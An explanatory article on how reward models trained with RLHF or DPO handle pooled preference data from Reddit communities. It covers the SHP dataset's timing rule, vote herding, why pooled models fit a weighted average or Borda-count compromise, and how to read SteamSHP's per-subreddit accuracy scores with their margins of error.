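# One reward model for many online communities: what pooled preference training gets right and wrong

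## How reward models learn from community votes

A reward model is a program that reads a question and a proposed answer and returns a single number, which is higher for the kind of answer people tend to prefer. Developers build one by collecting comparisons, in which someone chose between two answers to the same question, and training a language model until its scores agree with those choices. They then use the scores to train a second language model, the one users interact with, to write higher-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

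The comparisons come from many people, and developers usually combine them in one training set. This does little harm if everyone wants roughly the same thing from an answer. Online communities are a good place to study what happens when people want different things. Members of one forum may reward a long essay with references while members of another reward a quick reply, and the votes in both are public. Most of the direct evidence comes from Reddit, which hosts a very large number of such forums.

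### From comparisons to scores

Most preference data does not start as votes. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes paid labellers who follow detailed instructions, and chat products that show a user two answers and ask which is better. Both methods produce a preference pair: a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred one. The label is only relative, so both answers may be wrong.

To turn pairs into scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and answer a beats answer b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). An answer with three times the strength of its rival then wins three times in four. Neural networks more naturally produce numbers that can be negative, so we write each strength as e^r, where r is the model's score. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(a) gives

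P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 2*, only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A reward of 4.2 therefore has meaning only relative to another answer's reward.

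The reward model itself is normally a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. During training it scores both answers in a pair and incurs a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)).

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores two points lower. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs, usually in a single pass through the data, since repeated passes tend to make the model memorise it.

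This loss doesn't account for how strongly people preferred one answer, since a landslide and a near-tie get the same label. Meta added a margin term for its language model Llama 2 that required a bigger gap in score for stronger preferences, but Lambert reports that Meta dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy. Developers hold back some pairs from training and count how often the model scores the preferred answer higher; guessing gets 50%. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to compare reward models across Reddit communities. The measure is convenient but can mislead. A model gets full credit for a pair however small the gap between its two scores, and the test doesn't directly measure what developers ultimately care about, the quality of the answers that the tuned system writes. Lambert, in *Lecture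 8*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" for this reason.

In RLHF, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The people who made the comparisons play no part at this stage, so if the reward model's single score does not preserve their disagreements, the policy cannot recover them.

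Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. Kumar and colleagues, who use DPO in their experiments, describe it as implicitly optimising the same objective as RLHF with more stability.

### From votes to preference pairs

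A subreddit is a Reddit forum with its own topic and rules, a name beginning with "r/", and volunteer moderators who enforce the rules. Users submit posts and comment on them, and any registered user can vote a post or comment up or down. An upvote adds one to the score and a downvote subtracts one. According to Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017), in *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, the score mainly determines the order in which readers see comments.

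Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford turned these scores into a training set, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). A comment posted ten minutes after the question collects more votes than one posted the next morning because readers have more time to see it. If the dataset simply labeled the higher-scoring of any two comments under a post as preferred, that label might mostly reflect which comment was posted first.

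SHP's answer is to keep a pair only when the comment with the higher score is also the later one. The later comment had less time to gather votes and still won, so a head start cannot explain its lead. When the earlier comment is ahead, nobody can separate its quality from its exposure, and the rule throws the pair away. (One line in the dataset's list of criteria has the timing backwards. The explanation above it and the time field in the data both go the way described here.)

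Here is an invented thread on r/AskBaking, where someone wants to know why their loaf came out dense.

| Comment | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 09:00 | 40 |
| B | 11:00 | 90 |
| C | 15:00 | 25 |

Three comments make three possible pairs. B was posted after A and outscored it, so "B preferred to A" goes into the dataset. A outscored C but had a six-hour head start, so that pair is discarded. The pair of B and C is discarded for the same reason. This leaves the dataset with no comparisons involving C, even though C may well be the best answer in the thread.

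Suppose a half-trained reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4. The lead of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that readers prefer B, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17 and the next update would make a larger correction. The model receives only the label, not the 90 and the 40.

SHP does keep those numbers as a score ratio, which is the preferred comment's score divided by the other's, here 90/40, or 2.25. Ratios are easier to compare across subreddits than differences because busy subreddits produce higher scores overall. The Stanford team suggests training only on pairs above some ratio, such as 2, and capping how many pairs any one post contributes. When they tried this on r/AskCulinary, with a minimum ratio of 2 and at most five pairs per post, the smaller training set gave higher accuracy on test pairs with ratios below 3.5. The ratio is still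 a rough measure of how strong a preference is. Scores of 4 and 2 give the same ratio as scores of 400 and 200, but a few more votes could reverse the first preference.

The full dataset has 385,563 pairs, spread very unevenly across 18 subreddits. r/AskEngineers supplies 62,888 pairs and r/AskSocialScience 3,041. The five largest subreddits (engineering, cooking, baking, academia and the debating forum r/ChangeMyView) account for 62% of the pairs, while r/AskHistorians contributes less than 1%. Anyone who trains one model on all the pairs, as the team did for its SteamSHP reward models, is training mostly on a few communities' tastes.

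The team chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts ask a question or give an instruction, readers value replies for being helpful, and replies need some objective basis beyond personal experience. From these it took text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10, leaving out edited posts and adult material. It excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the post's author. It split the data by post so that no thread appears in both the training and test sets.

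SHP includes a pair of comments only if both have a score of at least 2. Since every comment starts at 1, even the lower-scoring comment has more upvotes than downvotes. A reward model trained on SHP therefore learns to tell a decent answer from a better one, but gets almost no examples of what a community dislikes.

### What a vote total leaves out

The timing rule addresses unequal exposure, but it cannot correct the distortion that arises because Reddit users can see the current score before they vote. Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral measured this effect on a news site similar to Reddit by randomly altering the ratings of 101,281 comments. MIT News reports that an artificial boost made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate a comment favourably and raised the average final rating by 25%. Other users mostly corrected artificial negative ratings.

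On Reddit, the result was nearly the reverse. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) had a program cast one random vote on each of tens of thousands of comments, left a control group alone, and checked the scores four days later. A downvote cut the final score by 37.4% on average. An upvote did not significantly change the average, though tests on the full distribution of scores showed a small upward shift. They attribute the asymmetry to visibility, because Reddit displays only the top 200 comments by default, and in a big thread one early downvote may be enough to push a comment out of sight.

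The Reddit experiment is the closer guide to SHP, which consists of comments, and it suggests that some good answers sank early for reasons unrelated to their quality. Those answers then either drop out of the data or appear as the losing half of a pair. Upward herding probably distorts the score ratios more than the labels. A late comment has to overtake an established favourite to win a pair, but once it is ahead, its visibility can turn a modest lead into a large one. According to the dataset's own documentation, preferences might have been different if users had voted independently, with scores hidden.

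Herding may also be worse in some communities than in others. In the experiment that MIT News describes, positive herding appeared for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news. If subreddits differ in the same way, votes in some of them are a noisier record of members' views, and that noise will make a reward model look less accurate there than it is.

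*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, a 2015 paper on Reddit posts, guesses that 0.25% of daily visitors vote on what they view, though its data did not measure this directly. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. *I run the world's largest historical outreach project* (Gilbert, 2020) summarises a 2016 census of r/AskHistorians subscribers. The 3,893 respondents had an average age of 27, 81% were male, and only 20% had a history degree or were studying for one. Votes on r/AskHistorians therefore come largely from interested amateurs judging answers written to an academic standard, which is one reason not to read "preferred" as "correct". The Stanford team gives the same warning about SHP in general.

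A comment's score can also hide disagreement, and the preference of whichever side prevailed is then treated as the whole community's. A comment with 30 upvotes and no downvotes has a score of 31, and so does one with 530 upvotes and 500 downvotes. SHP records the share of positive votes for each post but not for each comment, so users of the dataset cannot tell the two cases apart. Gilbert cites research on two subreddits for supporters of political candidates, where users upvoted content that confirmed the majority's view. This made the content more visible and brought it more upvotes.

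The choice of subreddits also biases the data. The team required subreddits where answers have some objective basis, which steered them away from communities where people want different answers because they hold different values. Kumar and colleagues likewise describe SHP as largely a collection of knowledge-seeking forums, and they built a separate dataset, ComPRed, to find sharper disagreements. r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, is a partial exception and supplies about 11% of the pairs. Even so, doing well on all 18 SHP communities is weak evidence that a reward model would do well on r/Conservative.

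### How norms get into the votes

Communities that share values can still prefer different answers, because they differ in what they think a good answer looks like. Tran and Ostendorf (2016), in *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, modeled the writing style of each of eight subreddits, using common words, local jargon and patterns of grammar. In all eight, discussions closer to the subreddit's usual style tended to score higher, with rank correlations from 0.13 on r/fitness to 0.53 on r/politics. Discussions closer to its usual topics did not, and in several cases they tended to score lower. Horne and colleagues compared high-scoring and low-scoring comments in 11 subreddits and found that some features associated with high scores in one community were associated with low scores in another. These correlations are what one would expect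 if voters were enforcing unwritten standards, but popular threads may also attract regulars who already write in the community's style.

Two large history subreddits take similar questions but have different standards for answers. r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with cited sources, while r/History, as Kumar and colleagues note, does not enforce such rules. Gilbert lists the r/AskHistorians requirements: original, in-depth and comprehensive answers, no jokes or anecdotes, and no reliance on Wikipedia. Writers must provide their sources only if someone asks, though many include them from the start. According to the American Historical Association, specialists certified by the moderators often write answers as long as an undergraduate essay. r/History is a place for discussion, according to its sidebar, and comments should be on topic and contribute something.

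r/AskHistorians maintains its standard partly through votes, but moderators also remove answers that fall short, often before many people can vote on them. In one thread that Gilbert examined, the question had 15,023 upvotes, but moderators removed most of the responses and left only two top-level comments, both written by moderators. SHP excludes moderators' comments, so it could not include any pairs from such a thread. In the pairs it does include, both answers have usually already passed moderation. A reward model trained on these pairs may learn which of two scholarly answers readers prefer without ever being trained on the unsourced two-line replies that the community does not tolerate.

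On r/History, that two-line reply can stay up, and it can score higher than the essay if it is clear and posted at the right time. If the same question and the same two answers were posted to both subreddits, the resulting labels may well favor opposite answers.

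## What a single model learns when communities disagree

Suppose a developer puts votes from r/AskHistorians and r/History into one training set and drops the subreddit names. A reward model trained on this set is a pooled model, meaning that it learns from every community's pairs with no record of where each pair came from. How well it serves each community depends on how the communities differ.

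### Different topics and opposite rankings

Readers of r/AskBaking may reward a fix they can try tonight, while readers of r/AskEngineers reward a calculation with its assumptions spelled out. One reward model can fit both preferences because the two communities mostly discuss different things. The prompt shows the topic, so the model can learn to score quick fixes highly on baking questions and calculations highly on engineering questions.

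The history subreddits are a harder case. If r/AskHistorians prefers a sourced essay and r/History prefers a two-line reply to the same question, the answers form a contested pair. A contested pair is two answers to the same prompt that two communities rank in opposite order. The model's inputs are identical in both threads, so it ranks the answers the same way for both communities and is wrong for one of them, even with a larger model or ten times as many votes.

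Communities can also rank a pair the same way but differ in how strongly they prefer the winner. If 90% of one community's labels favour the essay and 60% of the other's do, a pooled model can rank the pair correctly for both. Its predicted probability will be wrong for both, but pairwise accuracy won't show this because it measures only the order.

In real data, the same question rarely appears word for word in two subreddits, and its phrasing often hints at where it was posted. Tran and Ostendorf found that subreddits have measurable writing styles, which suggests such hints are common. A pooled model can use them, so it may do better on disputed questions than the strict case allows.

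A pooled reward model may also do worse on comparisons that nobody disputes, because one function may not be flexible enough to fit several topics at once. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a result about reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features of each answer. In some constructed cases, every annotator prefers one answer and the fitted model still ranks it lower. A single set of weights has to serve all the comparisons, so the model can get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to get more numerous ones right. The result shows only that this can happen, and many developers train the features along with the weights. Still, low accuracy for a small community does not prove that its members disagree with anyone, because the model may have fitted their preferences badly.

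### The pooled model fits a weighted average

Take one contested pair and write d for the model's score gap, r(answer 1) − r(answer 2). Community c supplies a share w_c of the labels on this pair and prefers answer 1 with probability p_c. A label drawn at random from the pool then favours answer 1 with probability

p = Σ w_c p_c.

The model's average loss on the pair is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

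The slope of this function is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. With enough data, the model's predicted probability converges on the average of the communities' probabilities, weighted by how much data each supplied. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls this target the conditional preference distribution, which gives the probability, for each prompt and pair of answers, that one answer is preferred to the other in the data.

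Each community's weight depends only on how much data it contributes. In SHP, r/AskEngineers has about twenty times as many pairs as r/AskSocialScience, so it would have about twenty times the influence on a question both communities might answer. On questions that only social scientists discuss, there are no pairs from other subreddits to outweigh those from r/AskSocialScience.

In an invented example, community A supplies 70% of the data and prefers answer 1 with probability 0.9, while community B supplies 30% and prefers it with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which matches neither community's preference. Because this is above one half, the model scores answer 1 higher. That ranking agrees with 90% of A's labels but only 20% of B's, much worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

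A's preference can prevail here even if A supplies less than half the labels. A's labels are more lopsided than B's, so the pooled probability stays above one half as long as A supplies more than about 43% of all labels.

Most pairs are probably not contested, so we assume that only a fifth of pairs in both communities' data follow this pattern. On the other four fifths, both communities prefer the same answer with probability 0.9.

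| | Community A | Community B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90% | 76% | 85.8% |
| Best model given the community | 90% | 88% | 89.4% |
| Difference | 0 points | 12 points | 3.6 points |

The bottom row shows the accuracy each community loses because the pooled model cannot tell whose pairs it is scoring. B loses 12 points and A loses none, but the overall score falls by only 3.6 points because B's pairs make up less than a third of the test set. If B supplied 5% of the data, B would still lose 12 points, but the overall score would fall by only 0.6, which a developer could easily put down to chance. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, even treats any model trained on mixed data as a model of the majority group.

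*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) measured something similar using two labelling instructions instead of two communities. It used a public dataset of chatbot conversations in which labellers picked the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless reply in the other half. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half agreed with 72.6% of held-out helpfulness labels. A model trained on both halves, with twice as much data but no indication of which instruction applied, agreed with 68.2% of them.

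The combined model also did worse on harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the combined model. Both objectives lost something here, whereas the larger community in the invented example loses nothing. The two halves of the combined data were equal in size, so neither objective had a built-in majority and the model had to trade them off pair by pair.

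### Strong preferences count for less than their strength

The pooled model puts answer 1 ahead by log(0.69/0.31) = 0.80 points, which is less than the weighted mean of the communities' own gaps. A model fitted to A alone would put answer 1 ahead by log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 points, and a model fitted to B alone would put it behind by 1.39. The weighted mean of these gaps is 0.7 × 2.20 − 0.3 × 1.39 = 1.12.

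The two figures differ because training averages probabilities, and the sigmoid that links gaps to probabilities flattens at both ends. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that the population's preference is the average of the sigmoids of people's individual gaps, but standard training treats it as the sigmoid of their average gap. This approximation works when people's gaps are similar and gets worse as they spread out.

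The flattening limits how much a strong objection can count. Suppose B comes to detest answer 1, so that B's gap goes from −1.39 to −10. The mean gap falls to −1.46, which favours answer 2. But B's probability of choosing answer 1 can only fall from 0.2 to roughly zero, which lowers the pooled probability only from 0.69 to 0.63. The model still ranks answer 1 first, because A's labels alone keep the pooled probability above one half however strongly B objects.

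Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*The Sign Estimator*, 2025) work out which people gain influence from this. They assume that rewards are linear in an answer's features and that the feature differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, standard training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, σ(1 − σ). This variance is near 0.25 on each pair for someone close to indifferent, but near zero for someone who almost always chooses the same way, who therefore gets almost no weight.

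Whether this is a defect depends on what the developer wants the score to represent. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously hurts students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that the opposite policy of catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

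The case for averaging gaps is even weaker for Reddit data, because an upvote doesn't record how strongly the voter feels. If all of a subreddit's members prefer essays, their labels will be nearly unanimous and the gap will be large, whether the preference is mild or passionate. The gap measures how consistently members vote one way, which is a poor proxy for how much they care.

For developers who do want the average reward, Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the usual loss with one that counts only wrongly ranked pairs. If individual preferences are scattered symmetrically around their mean, this recovers the order of the average rewards. In a simulation with artificial users modelled on real people, where they did not impose symmetry, the new loss cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help B, though, because a 70/30 split between two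 communities is not symmetric, and on a single contested pair, training with the new loss still ranks higher whichever answer wins more than half of the labels.

### Several answers at once, and Borda count

With three answers, the pooled probabilities may also be inconsistent with one another. This can happen if we add an answer 3 to the invented example, even though each community's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

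| Probability that | Community A | Community B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer 1 beats answer 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| answer 2 beats answer 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| answer 1 beats answer 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In a Bradley–Terry model, answer 1's lead in score over answer 3 must equal its lead over answer 2 plus answer 2's lead over answer 3. In the pooled column, those two leads are 0.80 and −0.36, which sum to 0.44 and imply a probability of 0.61 that answer 1 is preferred to answer 3. But that probability is 0.69 in both communities, so no three scores can reproduce the pooled column, even though each community is easy to fit on its own. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of Bradley–Terry populations need not be Bradley–Terry itself. Statisticians call a single reward model of such a population misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters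 matches the process that produced the data.

Training then settles on a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean any information that affects people's labels but never reaches the model, such as the annotator's identity, the instruction they followed or, in a pooled model, the subreddit. An answer's Borda count, named after an equivalent eighteenth-century voting rule, is the average probability that it beats another answer from the same set. The paper's main theorem shows that the compromise under hidden context is a ranking by Borda count, if the reward model is trained with the standard loss.

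The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and unlimited data. It also assumes that the model can give each answer any score independently of the others, and that there is a small penalty on large scores so that exactly one solution is best.

The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's score is zero. If we ignore the penalty, this means an answer's average predicted win rate against the others equals its average actual win rate. A higher score always goes with a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates to Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

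In the table, the average win rates are 0.69 for answer 1, 0.45 for answer 3 and 0.36 for answer 2. The pooled model therefore ranks the answers 1, 3, 2, which is A's ranking. It puts B's first choice, answer 2, last.

Because Borda count favours answers that do tolerably well against all the others, the winner is not always the larger group's choice and can be an answer that nobody much likes. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers: one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but medium summaries narrowly have the highest Borda count. A model trained on both history subreddits could similarly come to prefer a few unsourced paragraphs, too thin for r/AskHistorians and too long for r/History. Halpern and colleagues present the same tendency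 more favourably, as a preference for compromise over answers that a narrower majority backs and others strongly oppose.

The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the data. Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to DPO and to answers drawn with unequal frequency. In one of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about answers 1 and 2, and a third answer is neither group's favourite. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the model's ranking of the other two. Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct this. On Reddit, the mix of answers depends on who replied and when, and on which pairs SHP keeps.

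They then looked for the effect in real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, with respondents grouped by political leaning. They estimated each group's rewards from its answers and calculated Borda rankings under different mixes of options. Some change in the mix altered the ranking in 20% of the questions and the top choice in 136 questions, or about 9%. They also report that Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking in most cases, possibly because the groups often answered alike. The compromise therefore matters on a minority of questions, roughly as one would expect if most pairs are uncontested.

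Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context acts like ordinary noise, shifting each answer's value independently and with the same distribution. Two communities with different tastes cannot meet this condition. When a reader comes from r/AskHistorians, the value of the essay rises and the value of the quick reply falls, so the two shifts are not independent.

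SHP also departs from the theorem because its labels come from vote totals, not individual votes. Halpern and colleagues point out that taking a majority vote on every pair first leads to a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. SHP does something close to this within each subreddit, and training then averages across subreddits. The labels therefore omit the views of a minority within a community, though a community that is itself in the minority still pulls the pooled probability towards its view.

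### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

A developer who sees only the pooled labels has no direct way to spot a contested pair. A probability of 0.69 could come from disagreement between A and B, or from one community in which everybody wavers and picks answer 1 about 69% of the time. It could even come from people who mostly have no preference and choose at random because the form requires a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that labels of this kind identify only the average preference. Their model makes the favorable assumption that people with no preference choose as if tossing a fair coin. A biased coin would obscure the average as well.

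Asking the same person twice would show whether the disagreement is lasting. If everyone in A counts as one type of person and everyone in B as another, two labels drawn at random from the whole pool disagree 43% of the time, while two labels from the same type disagree 22% of the time. In the single wavering community, both figures would be 43%. Saravanan and colleagues show that, if a person's repeated answers are independent of each other, the difference between the two rates is always half the variance between types, which they call persistent disagreement.

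This limits what one can conclude from methods that look for hidden context in anonymous data. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. The text explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, but only 0.53 for the two together. The drop was a real sign that the inputs lacked something. But their definition of hidden context includes one person's random inconsistency, so a low figure does not by itself show that groups disagree.

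According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, a mixture of Bradley–Terry populations cannot in general be recovered from its pooled comparisons. A mixture of exactly two populations can be, apart from exceptional cases, if there are at least five items and the data compare every item with every other. Reddit threads seldom meet these conditions after SHP's timing rule is applied.

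Even a developer who accepts the idea of a single score and only wants it to equal the average reward runs into the same obstacle. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, given at least two answers, at least two types of user and choice probabilities that vary smoothly with reward. One of their proofs works by dilution. Take any population, add a large number of people who are indifferent between all the answers, and multiply everyone else's rewards so that the averages stay the same. As the indifferent share grows, the labels approach coin flips, whatever the original ranking was. An algorithm that sees coin flips cannot know which ranking to return. (Another of their proofs uses a version of Arrow's theorem, a classic result on the limits of voting rules, and they cite related work on MaxMin-RLHF that bounds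 how well a policy tuned on one reward can serve a subgroup.)

More information about the annotators removes this obstacle, but the developer has to discard some of the data. Suppose that every type of user is equally common and that a representative of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can then recover the average by training only on the pairs where all the types agree. With A and B at equal size, both choose answer 1 in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and both choose answer 2 in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They therefore agree in 26% of cases, and answer 1 wins 69% of those, which corresponds to a gap of 0.81. This equals A's gap plus B's gap, so halving it gives the mean. The developer discards the other 74% of cases, where A and B disagree.

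They also prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods that train the policy directly, as DPO does. The proof assumes that there are more than three types, that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and that the loss depends on the prompt and answers only through the trained policy and its starting model. Under these assumptions, any loss that finds the right policy must ignore every case of disagreement. They suggest instead training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but requires training and storing several models.

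To test the approach on a language model, the researchers relabelled a public dataset with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, while one trained on unanimous labels reached 93.9%. Each unanimous label required several judgements, because the researchers repeatedly sampled all three types on each pair until they agreed. Real communities disagree about more than length, so the experiment mainly confirms that the mathematics works with a real model.

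Reddit votes do not come in the form these remedies need, because each pair of comments belongs to one thread in one subreddit, and nobody asks r/History's members to vote on an r/AskHistorians thread. But the dataset records the subreddit, so disagreements between subreddits become hidden context only when the developer leaves out the subreddit's name.

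## Reading an accuracy score for each community

A developer who trains a pooled model can still use the subreddit names at test time to compute the model's accuracy on the held-out pairs from each subreddit. Stanford published these scores for SteamSHP, the two reward models it trained on SHP, and the smaller model's accuracy varies by almost 16 points across subreddits. A low score may mean that pooling has failed that community, but it can also have several other causes, some of them unrelated to disagreement between communities.

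### SteamSHP's scores

SteamSHP comes in two sizes, with 780 million and 3 billion parameters, both small by current standards and built on Google's FLAN-T5 language models. It is also an early reward model: Stanford NLP put the files of the larger version, *SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl* (2023), online in February 2023. Stanford NLP's model cards, *SteamSHP-Large* and *SteamSHP-XL*, describe the training and results.

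Each model takes a post and two comments as input and outputs the letter A or B to predict which comment readers will prefer. The input doesn't include the subreddit's name, so both are pooled models. To score a single answer, a developer puts it in position A, leaves B empty and uses the probability that the model outputs "A" as the score. Ranking comments by these separate scores lowers accuracy by only about half a point.

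The training data combined SHP with the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of chatbot conversations. Stanford used 125,000 of the about 392,000 available pairs. It skipped pairs that did not fit into 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) even after it shortened the post, because training did not converge on longer inputs. As in its r/AskCulinary experiment, it kept only SHP pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, and at most five pairs per post. It did not apply these limits to the Anthropic pairs, so they may make up about a third of the final training set.

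The smaller model got 72.0% of the test pairs right and the larger one 72.8%. The table shows nine of the 18 subreddits, ordered by the number of training pairs in SHP before filtering. The last column is the 95% margin of error for the smaller model, calculated from the full number of test pairs.

| Subreddit | Training pairs | Test pairs | 780M model | 3B model | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
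| r/AskEngineers | 57,096 | 2,638 | 71.5% | 71.8% | ±1.7 |
| r/AskCulinary | 45,710 | 2,563 | 72.0% | 72.0% | ±1.7 |
| r/AskBaking | 44,007 | 1,544 | 66.6% | 67.4% | ±2.4 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 38,173 | 1,836 | 69.8% | 70.4% | ±2.1 |
| r/LegalAdvice | 21,170 | 1,011 | 79.6% | 80.7% | ±2.5 |
| r/AskPhilosophy | 10,307 | 677 | 68.4% | 69.1% | ±3.5 |
| r/AskHistorians | 3,264 | 164 | 74.8% | 74.8% | ±6.6 |
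| r/AskCarGuys | 3,227 | 117 | 73.0% | 75.7% | ±8.0 |
| r/AskSocialScience | 2,706 | 188 | 82.3% | 73.1% | ±5.5 |

(The two cards agree to four decimal places on r/AskCulinary, r/AskAcademia, r/AskHistorians and the Anthropic data. With some 2,500 test pairs on r/AskCulinary alone, that would be an odd coincidence, and someone may have copied figures from one card to the other.)

### How much of the spread is chance

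The margins come from the usual formula for a proportion,

margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n),

where a is the accuracy and n is the number of test pairs. On r/AskCarGuys, 117 pairs give a margin of 8 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 81%. A single pair there is worth almost a point. On r/AskBaking, 1,544 pairs narrow the margin to 2.4 points.

The real margins of error are wider than this because Stanford could fit only 18,621 of the 20,753 test pairs into the token limit. Some communities lost a larger share of their pairs than others. The published accuracy for r/AskHistorians, 74.76%, matches 77 correct answers out of 103, and no other total up to the subreddit's full 164 pairs produces it. More than a third of its test pairs are therefore missing, presumably those with the longest answers. This is a serious gap for a community that rewards long answers,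 and it widens the margin to about 8 points.

Pairs from the same post aren't independent either. Stanford collected at most 7,500 posts per subreddit and put 5% of them in the test set, so r/AskBaking's 1,544 test pairs come from no more than about 375 posts, an average of at least four pairs per post. If the model misjudges one popular comment, it can get several pairs wrong at once. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, accounts for this by resampling whole clusters, in this case posts, to estimate the error. If each post had four pairs with a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, the margin on r/AskBaking would grow from 2.4 to about 3 points. Understated margins may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard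 errors 40 to 60% too small.

The highest score in the table, for r/AskSocialScience, is also one of the least reliable. The two models' scores there are consistent with 130 evaluated pairs, of which the smaller model got 107 right and the larger one 95. It would be surprising if a model four times the size were really 9 points less accurate on this subreddit. When Gerard and Volkova (2026) reran the larger model for *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, it scored 80% there.

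*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this sort of error makes groups look more different than they are. On average, the variance of the measured accuracies equals the variance of the true accuracies plus the mean of the squared standard errors, so one can estimate the second term and subtract it. For the smaller SteamSHP model, this reduces the standard deviation across the 18 subreddits from 4.4 points to 3.8. The gap between the best and worst subreddits is more misleading, because chance alone would make it roughly 8 points even if all 18 had the same true accuracy.

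Still, most of the spread is real. r/LegalAdvice and r/AskBaking each have more than a thousand test pairs, and their scores differ by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Accounting for posts that supply several pairs would widen that margin, but it would stay well under 13 points.

### Other reasons for a low score

A shortage of training pairs doesn't explain the low scores, since the smallest subreddits do best. On the smaller model, the five subreddits with the fewest training pairs average 77% and the five with the most average 71%. This is only weak evidence that the pool's largest contributors don't crowd out the rest. When a small subreddit has its own topics, no larger subreddit contributes conflicting preferences about them. A score of 77% also doesn't show whether a model built for that community would have reached 78% or 88%.

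Some topics may be harder to judge than others, but they aren't necessarily the more technical ones. Accuracy is 78.9% on r/AskPhysics and 66.6% on r/AskBaking. The model has to predict votes, which doesn't require identifying the correct answer. Voters may follow cues, such as confidence or completeness, that are easier to detect in some subreddits than in others.

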